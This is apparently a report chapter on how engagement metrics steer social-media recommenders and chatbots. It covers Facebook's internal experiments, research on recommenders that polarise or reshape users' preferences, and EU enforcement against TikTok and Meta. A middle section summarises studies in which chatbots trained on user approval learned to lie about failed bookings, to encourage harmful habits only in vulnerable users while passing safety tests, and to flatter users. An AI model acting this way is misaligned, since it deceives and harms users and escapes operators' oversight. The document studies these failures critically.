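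### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", which Facebook engineers and data scientists told colleagues about in November 2020. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and the feed then ranked those posts lower.

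In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts. They also opened Facebook less often, which lowered a metric called sessions that executives watched closely. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave this as the reason for trying another approach. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

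Users' answers did change the ranking, but the number of visits limited how much. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the fall in sessions or for the benefit of either version, so outsiders cannot work out how many visits Facebook was willing to give up, if any.

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never makes a change to News Feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the Times's sources had no power to make decisions. His statement is compatible with usage being the deciding factor among several. The passage the Times quotes from the summary includes no other reason.

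Facebook could have defended itself better by arguing that people may call a political quarrel bad for the world and still want to follow it. If so, sessions fell partly because the feed showed people less of what they wanted. The company could have checked this by asking people in the test which feed they preferred.

Facebook could change its ranking weights quickly when executives wanted to. Days after the presidential election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of publishers' journalism. Mainstream news became more prominent and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

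### Operators that accepted a lower figure

Operators sometimes accept a fall in a metric they have long pursued. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks, and views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there. YouTube later added surveys, because people also spend time on videos they regret. It asks some viewers to rate a video out of five stars, counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued", and trains a model to predict ratings for viewers who don't answer.

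Facebook made a similar claim in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Weeks later he told investors that the company had already cut time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. That cut came from showing fewer viral videos in late 2017, so it does not measure the effect of the January change. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook had also been worried about declining comments and other activity, and that its new weights on comments and reshares rewarded angry posts.

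These cases show that operators do not always judge a change by the metric in dispute. They are less encouraging for somebody who rejects engagement altogether, since YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and Facebook replaced time spent with comments, which are all measures of engagement. Surveys are a larger concession because ranking by predicted ratings need not reward long viewing. But the operator writes the question, decides how much the answer counts, and can still reject the resulting change if it loses too many visits.

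### Retention as a reason to listen

Some changes that users want eventually benefit the operator too. Suppose the video app loses 2% of its remaining users every month, and the rejected ranking would reduce this to 1.9%. (These figures are also illustrative.) After one month, visits would still be about 0.4% lower than under the old ranking. They would be equal after five months and 0.7% higher after a year. An operator that relied on a two-week test would therefore reject a change that was good for business.

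Probably the best argument that operators will listen to users without being forced to is that listening helps keep them on the platform. Platform experts told Milli and colleagues that surveys improve retention, and in a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a compulsive feed eventually drives people away.

Retention can be much harder to model than quick reactions, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) caution in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes work on Meta's chatbot. They looked for a quick signal that correlates with retention and found one in the heart emoji that users can add to an answer. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention, defined as being active between the eighth and fourteenth day. That is a short time for a user to discover that a product is bad for her. The figure is also a correlation,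 so it does not show that a model designed to earn more hearts would keep more people.

Retention also gives an operator no reason to help the guitar student who wants to need the app less, or people who stay only because their friends do. Correcting the system for them would reduce their visits in both the short and long term.

### Longer horizons and changed preferences

A system with a longer horizon may also get more reward by changing its users. The horizon is the number of steps, or successive actions, over which the system adds up its reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, focusing on reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based training that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

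A recommender with a longer horizon can protect users from clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. With a horizon of one step, a recommender promotes clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

In another example, a longer horizon does harm. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Recommending one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who would score each further one at +100. Three recommendations total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him.

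Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original one. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the person's preferences change than it ever could without the change, it will have an incentive to cause the change when its horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but brings back clickbait, so an operator cannot solve both problems by adjusting the horizon.

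### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as influencing a user's opinions or preferences to earn more engagement later. They count a system as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences.

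Their simulation has five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that offers each user 30 left-wing, centrist or right-wing political articles, one at a time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more attached to their own side, an effect that some studies of social media have found.

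In this illustration, the system would get more clicks by first showing the user articles that annoy her. She has a 0.4 chance of clicking on each left-wing article, so thirty of them would bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles, each with a 0.1 chance of a click, annoyed her enough to raise the 0.4 to 0.7. Showing her those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would bring an average of 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.7 = 16.2 clicks.

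The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side, and the rest showing what the user now wanted more than before. It used this strategy on left-wing and right-wing users alike, including new users whose preferences had not appeared in training. It could not polarise centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

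The result does not show that real feeds do this, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, in an environment they describe as greatly simplified. They also found that a crude strategy without deliberate tampering got a similar number of clicks. They regard this as a warning, since the software kept learning to tamper even though tampering brought few extra clicks. But the finding also suggests that operators might be able to prevent tampering without losing much engagement.

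Tampering would weaken users' power to correct the objective differently from value capture, in which someone adopts the operator's metric as her own. A user polarised by a feed may never think about metrics, but she will click more and have less to complain about.

### Which version of the user should judge

An operator that wanted to avoid changing its users' preferences could penalise a system for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users, whose tastes drifted over ten rounds towards whatever the recommender could easily supply. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

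| What the recommender maximised | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over all rounds | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement over all rounds, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column of scores shows the engagement an operator would see. The system that planned ahead without a penalty scores best on this measure but worst when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduces that system's engagement by 30%, about 150 times the loss that the illustrative launch rule permits. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and that real users are more complicated.

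A system should not hold people to their initial preferences forever, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that judge the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Rewards any change that she ends up approving |
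| Hers at the start | Can lock her into them |
| Those she would have had without the system | Rules out help to improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Hers for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

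Under the last answer, the system may do only what every possible version of the user would find at least as good as having no system, so it would leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have not settled the theory.

On a feed, the operator chooses between these answers. A recommender that adds up clicks over a long period uses the user's preferences at the time of each click, whether or not anyone at the company intended this. A user might prefer her feed to follow what she wanted in January, before she spent a year using it, but no setting described so far lets her choose that.

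### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A recommender can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write whatever will please its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users' approval is the training signal. They started with small open models that had already had safety training, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the small models on these ratings over several rounds.

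The four settings were conversations about personal problems, help with travel bookings, advice on whether to do something risky, and political questions. At first, harmful answers could win the approval of every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users' destructive habits, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An operator relying on average ratings would also have trouble noticing, because the users the chatbot harmed gave it a thumbs up.

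Two remedies had limited success. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of booking.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they call their set-up for risky advice unrealistic. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real people rewarding harmful answers. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish how often training on real feedback would have the same effect.

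Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on model size and setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models of different sizes in three adapted versions of these settings, where half the users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated vulnerable users than others. This difference tended to be smaller for larger models in conversations about personal problems (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but larger for them in the risky advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

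They trace the reversal to features such as whether the model acted as a therapist and how openly the prompt revealed that a user was vulnerable. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful. The training method may also matter. Their method reinforces only answers that a model already gives fairly often, so the model's earlier safety training offers some protection. Williams and colleagues used a method in which a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well enough. Both studies used language models to simulate users, so neither can establish what happens with people.

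A test with real users found milder effects. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users give to about one message in a thousand. When training put a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them in a live test, and with a weight of 0.3 they gave 28% more. The model's tone became more bubbly and its helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, it began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This is far less serious than encouraging a drug habit, but in both cases the model found an easy way to win approval.

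The same team proposes to block releases that are predicted to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety. If users wanted a less gushing chatbot, the hearts check might block it.

Other operators have become wary of such signals for their own reasons, as OpenAI did after GPT-4o's flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, concludes that predicted user approval is unsuitable as a direct training goal. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skip it after a useful clarifying question. The team now uses these predictions only as an additional score when ranking possible answers. By contrast, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes behavioural signals as directly reflecting users' real preferences. An operator's view of these signals determines whether it will look for any other evidence.

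### Control over the evidence

Anyone who suspects that a system harms its users, or has changed them, needs evidence independent of the disputed metric. Operators hold most of that evidence and decide which studies to continue.

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies filed a document about a 2020 project called Mercury (*Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, Reuters report in Insurance Journal, 2025). Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen had studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook (an earlier version of the report, Reuters (2025), also mentions Instagram). According to internal documents, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing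 media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. It quotes a staff researcher who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and said the full record would show that Meta had listened to parents for over a decade and made real changes to protect teenagers.

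The filing is an accusation by Meta's opponents. The documents it quotes were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The criticism of the method could also be right, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. But that would be a reason to run a better study, perhaps a longer one with measures that depend less on expectations. If the filing is accurate, Meta chose to stop the research instead, and its users had no way to know the research had existed.

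Meta has also supported research that could embarrass it. Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) reports on the largest experiment of this type, in which people deactivated their accounts before the presidential election. The results suggest that leaving Facebook may have made them less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The study was part of the same project as Guess and colleagues' test of chronological feeds. Meta's own researchers started the partnership with outside academics, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, and Meta paid the research costs, as *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* acknowledges. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could publish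 what they found, but another project would need Meta's agreement.

Researchers who work without an operator's help usually have too few participants to measure small effects. As an illustration, suppose that the standard deviation of visits per person is about equal to the mean. An experiment with 5,000 volunteers in two equal groups, about the size of the one that Gauthier and colleagues ran on X, could then measure a change in visits only to within about 5.5%. Measuring it to within 0.5% would require about 300,000 people in each group. Outsiders can therefore detect large effects on opinions or mood, but usually only the operator can detect the small losses of visits that may determine whether a change is launched.

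Outsiders have also lost some of their tools. In 2023, X ended researchers' free access to its main data interface. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and academics had used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. None of these tools would show the results of an operator's launch tests or user surveys.

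Regulators also know too little, although European law gives them rights to platforms' data. In its August 2025 call for bids, the European Commission asked for "comprehensive user models" of how people interact with the largest platforms' recommender systems, as Fabbri quotes it. The call also covers how often users switch to a non-profiled feed, give explicit feedback or change other settings, which operators can presumably count from their own logs. The user models could help the Commission see whether a control is easy to find and whether people use it. But if they only predict what users do, they will have the same gap as the operators' own models. To learn whether people are content with the objective, the Commission would also have to ask them, preferably after some time away from the feed.

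## Recourse through regulators, dispute bodies and outside software

An operator that judges every change by how many visits are lost can reject changes its users want. Regulators don't have to apply that test, and neither do programmers who write software to reorder a feed on the user's own screen.

The table compares seven routes. The first five depend on the DSA and so exist only in the European Union.

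| Route | Who can start it | What it can produce | Time | Does it reach the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform (Article 20) | Someone whose post or account the platform restricted, or who reported a post | Reversal of that decision | No fixed deadline | No |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | The same people | A ruling that does not bind the platform | Normally up to 90 days | No |
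| Complaint to a national regulator | Any user, or an organisation acting for her | An investigation, then orders and fines | 13 months before Ireland opened its cases on Meta | Only where the DSA has a rule about feeds |
| Systemic risk case (Articles 34 and 35) | The European Commission | Binding commitments or a fine | Over two and a half years so far for TikTok | Yes, if the objective causes certain harms |
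| Access to data (Article 40) | Researchers | Evidence | Months | No |
| Re-ranking software | Anyone with a suitable browser | A new order for posts the platform has already sent | Immediate | No, but it weakens the objective's hold on her |
| A choice of ranking algorithms | Any user of a service that offers it | A feed with a different objective | Immediate | Yes, for her own feed |

### Appeals over posts and accounts

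The DSA requires most online platforms to run an internal complaints system, and it lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. In Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen describes Article 21 as a right of appeal for users who disagree with a platform's moderation decision.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overruled the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

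These percentages don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people presumably appeal the decisions they have the best chance of overturning. Some users also win by default because the platform never supplies the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, overturned more than three quarters of the platform decisions in its first 1,500 rulings, including these default wins. By the end of March 2026, it had been able to review case material in fewer than 150 disputes over suspended accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*. Eder, Russo and colleagues also write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that what the system can do depends partly on whether platforms participate and are willing to share information.

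Until recently, people who appealed moderation decisions on Facebook or Instagram could not give their reasons. The European Commission objected to this in October 2025, and Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files of evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The promises became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

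Users can give reasons in a text box, but somebody has to consider them. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"; Ströbele Romero, 2026), Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored asks who will examine the evidence and how much of the work Meta will automate. Her group has documented more than 700 reports from across Europe this year, and account holders told it that their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to contact a campaign group, so her figures are compatible with the Commission's.

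None of this helps someone who objects to a ranking objective. Suppose a guitar teacher posts a lesson on Instagram. If Instagram removes or demotes it for breaking a rule, he can appeal. If the lesson ranks low because the model predicts few comments, he can't. Article 20 covers restrictions that a platform imposes on the ground that content is illegal or breaks its terms, and a low score from the normal operation of the ranking formula is not such a restriction.

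His student has even fewer options. She can report a video as illegal, and appeal if Instagram leaves it up, but the provoking posts in her feed are legal. The appeals system protects people who publish or report posts, but a viewer can't use it to argue that the platform is choosing posts by the wrong standard.

A national regulator can examine how a feed works, but a user's complaint has to allege breaches of specific provisions of the DSA. The complaint about Meta's non-profiled feed, which the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) published in redacted form, alleges breaches of three. The student could similarly complain that Meta hides a setting the law requires, but not that it optimises for watch time, because no article of the DSA prohibits that.

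### Duties to assess and reduce risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which apply to very large platforms, come closest to regulating the objective. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks its service creates, including risks to mental well-being, and to consider how its recommender system influences them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, and lists adapting the recommender system as one of them.

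The platform does the assessment itself, and TikTok's report for 2025 shows the weakness of this arrangement. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company treats "Concentrated Content", its name for videos on a theme that each obey the rules but may harm people through repetition. TikTok's main defence is dispersion, software meant to avoid a run of similar videos, but its report does not specify how much repetition it tolerates.

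TikTok rates the overall risk from online engagement as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium afterwards. To support the lower rating, it cites, among other evidence, the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion works on videos that break no rule, as Isola points out, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also counts how many people adopted the tools it offers, but this doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

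*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group without the changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. TikTok could probably have measured whether dispersion works by comparing that group with everyone else.

The Commission enforces these two articles, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings that mention recommender systems. The first, published on 6 February, concerned TikTok's "addictive design". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations can put people into "autopilot mode", and TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open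 the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll and implement effective screen-time breaks. It was vague about the ranking, asking only that TikTok adapt its recommender system.

On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Meta and was slightly more specific. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for the recommender system to become "less engagement-oriented". This demand concerns the system's objective, but it does not specify how much less the system should favour engagement or what should replace it. Meta disputes the allegations.

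### The November finding on TikTok's feed

The findings of 6 November 2026 examine the ranking in much more depth. They concern what the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* calls the rabbit hole effect: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. If someone watches or likes several videos about weight loss, the system counts this as interest and recommends more, even if she is watching because she is anxious about her body. The Commission believes that long runs of such videos can deepen sadness and anxiety and worsen eating disorders.

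Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to Martin. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules so that the case would be about repetition and not about removing content. They also obtained internal documents and data. One official said the investigators had not really needed the exact algorithm.

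The Commission also tested TikTok's remedies and found them ineffective. Dispersion did not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues saw similar relapses when they audited the same button, although they also found that it could work well at first. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission attributes this to the algorithm giving more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices.

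The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. According to an official cited in the Bulgarian report *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* (24 часа), pressing "Not interested" must have real significance, and TikTok should not treat it as secondary and then return to its old recommendations.

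An illustrative calculation shows what these changes could do. TikTok doesn't publish its weights, so the calculation uses X's from August, which are 0.5 for a like, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −43.2 for "Not interested". A user has a 4% chance of liking any given sad video or guitar lesson. She watches each sad video for a minute and each lesson for 15 seconds before picking up her guitar. After she has pressed "Not interested" on several sad videos, the model's estimate of the chance that she will press it on the next one is 0.4%.

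| Formula | Sad video, after she has pressed | Sad video, if she never pressed | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's August weights | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Weight on "Not interested" doubled | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Viewing time removed | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under the original weights, the sad video still ranks above the lesson after she objects to it, because a minute of viewing counts for more than her objection. Either increasing the button's weight or removing viewing time puts the lesson first. But a larger weight doesn't help someone who never presses the button, and most people rarely press it. Removing viewing time helps that person too, because the sad video loses its advantage and the two videos tie.

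The effect of disabling viewing time as a signal depends on what "disabling" means. TikTok could set the weight of viewing time in the score to zero, as in the last row, but likes and comments would remain in the formula, so the feed would still reward other engagement. Or it could stop using past viewing to predict what a person will do next, while still ranking videos by how long it expects people to watch. That would make the predictions worse without changing the objective.

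Still, this is close to the switch for viewing time that no app offered our user, and a public authority is requesting it for reasons unrelated to lost visits. An official told journalists that the investigation addressed a business model, and officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

### From a preliminary finding to a changed feed

No one has yet ordered TikTok or Meta to change a ranking. A preliminary finding is an accusation, and the company may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators. It can then find the company non-compliant and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept commitments from the company and make them binding.

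TikTok rejects the accusations. In February it called the Commission's account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November a spokesperson said that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate", and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (full statement in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The company is partly right, since its controls exist and sometimes work. The dispute is about whether they keep working when the user's behaviour suggests a different preference.

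The possible fines run to billions. Stokel-Walker mentions reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion (an illustrative calculation). For Meta, TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts the maximum above €12 billion. In the Dutch case over users' choice of feed, the District Court of Amsterdam capped Meta's penalty at €5 million, and the appeal court later raised the cap to €10 million.

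But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and had not fined the company by late November 2026, although it had accused it of breaking European rules five times, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) ("The European Union accused TikTok of pushing its users"). The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024. In early December 2026, Ströbele Romero quoted Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, who was still urging the Commission to finish its investigations of recommender systems. TikTok can change its feed's weights many times in two and a half years, so it may now be running a different formula from the one investigators first tested.

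Commitments settle a case faster than a contested decision, and both companies have used them. TikTok closed the advertising part of its case that way in December 2025. In 2024, after the Commission intervened, it withdrew the TikTok Lite rewards scheme, which gave people points for watching videos. A case about the For You feed could be settled the same way. The Commission and TikTok would then negotiate how much weight the feed must give to explicit preferences, and users would not take part.

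New legislation might settle some of this in advance. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Its effect would depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted. A literal reading would allow a formula that puts 99% of its weight on engagement and 1% on what children say they want.

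In the United States, the pressure has come largely from lawsuits over harm to children. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case brought by a majority of the states, TechCentral.ie reports. TikTok settled with Alabama, but Commission officials said that agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Claims for damages concern whether a product hurt people. They can make pursuing engagement more expensive, but a company that has paid may still rank content by engagement.

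### What researchers can find out

A case about a ranking needs evidence that the operator would often prefer to keep private. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a recommender system works, including how the platform tests it. It also lets researchers ask for data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and those vetted by a national regulator can apply for internal data to study systemic risks.

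The vetted route matters most for somebody who disputes a metric, since only internal data could show the results of an operator's launch tests and user surveys. Detailed rules for these applications took effect only on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it would be likely to make that argument about ranking weights. Only researchers can apply, and a researcher who finds that users are unhappy with the objective can publish the result but can't order the platform to change it.

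Researchers have struggled to get even public data from platforms. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not given them adequate access to it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The Commission describes researchers' access under the DSA as unprecedented. The law created a right to access that had previously depended on platforms' permission, but platforms have been slow to honour it.

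The Commission's own investigators obtained internal data from TikTok. According to Infobae, an official told Politico one figure from the case: only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-profiled feed. Gauthier and colleagues found a figure of 24% for the chronological feed on X, where the option is a tab. The samples and services differ, and a non-profiled video feed may be dull, but the gap is so wide that TikTok's figure probably reflects the design of the option as well as users' wishes.

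### The regulator's standard and the user's

If the Commission wins, critics can say that users still don't decide what counts as time well spent on the app, because an official in Brussels has simply taken over that decision from the operator.

The findings of February and July give this objection some support. The Commission's requests for screen-time breaks and an end to infinite scroll rest on the view that people should use the apps less. Many users would agree, but the Commission based this view on scientific research, internal documents and interviews with experts, and did not need to ask whether a given user accepts it. Somebody who enjoys a long evening of videos and has thought about it may find the breaks as unwelcome as our user finds autoplay. But the Commission asks for some changes only "by default", which would let that person switch the features back on.

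There is also doubt about whether the law allows these demands. One article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, suggested that the February findings might greatly improve users' digital well-being. Another, *Press-Release Governance* (2026), argues that the findings against Meta have a "contestable legal basis" and are better understood as strategic and symbolic. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to reduce risks to well-being, but they do not explicitly prohibit ranking by engagement. A court will probably have to decide how far this duty lets the Commission specify a platform's design.

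The objection that a regulator would be imposing an outsider's taste is much weaker against the remedy proposed in November. TikTok would have to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for as evidence of what they want, and the Commission would not have to decide that guitar lessons are better than comedy. TikTok could hardly raise the objection itself, since watch time is also a standard set by someone other than the user.

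However, a user's explicit preferences can conflict with her health, as when someone with an eating disorder types a request for dieting videos. Under the November remedy, TikTok should heed her request, but under Article 35 it must reduce the harm that repeated dieting videos do. If the Commission insists on protection, its standard overrides hers. That decision, like an operator's refusal, has to rest on evidence of harm that she can dispute. TikTok has a right to see the Commission's file, but she doesn't, and officials say their testing methods have to stay secret so that platforms can't design around them.

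A regulator's choice is more acceptable than an operator's because people can contest it. The Commission has to give reasons, courts can annul its decisions, and an elected parliament can change the law it applies. This still gives one user among hundreds of millions little say. But choices that affect everybody's feed require some common procedure, and regulators at least do not measure their success in minutes watched.

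The law's more serious limit is that it addresses a system's objective only as a source of harm. The guitar student isn't ill, she spends pleasant evenings on an app that serves a goal she doesn't share, and no risk assessment will ever list that mismatch. If TikTok removed viewing time from its formula to protect people with eating disorders, she would benefit only incidentally.

### Reordering the feed from outside

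A user can run software that applies her own standard without anyone having to prove harm. A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can reorder a feed in four steps.

1. The platform's server ranks posts as usual and sends a batch to the browser.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the user sees it.
3. A model scores every post by a standard that the platform did not choose.
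4. The extension changes the order, and the browser displays the result.

Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank users' feeds on X without the platform's participation. They published the results in *Science* in November 2025, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

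The researchers asked participants to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the hostile posts raised ratings by more than two points, and seeing more of them lowered ratings by a similar amount. The researchers compare this effect to about three years of change in the American public. It did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment lasted only ten days, so the effect may not last, and the participants had agreed to install the software.

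Outside researchers changed the order of a commercial feed without needing anyone's permission, which is the important result for a user who rejects a metric. They chose the standard for the new order, but the experimental feeds in which people set their own weights on values suggest that users could choose it instead.

But the extension can only rearrange the posts it receives. Suppose X starts with 3,000 candidate posts for our guitar student, 60 of them lessons, and only one lesson is among the 35 posts it sends. (Apart from the 35, these figures are illustrative.) The extension can move that lesson to the top, but it can't fetch the other 59 because X's formula has already discarded them. X also keeps learning from what she does with the rearranged feed, and it still applies the old weights to her behaviour.

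The method also depends on the platform technically. An extension has to recognise posts in the data the website sends, so a redesign can break it, whether or not the platform intends it. It works only in a browser, and most people use social networks through phone apps that do not allow extensions. Somebody has to pay for the model that scores the posts. Whoever runs the extension can see everything in the user's feed, including posts her friends meant only for each other, so she has to trust another party with that information.

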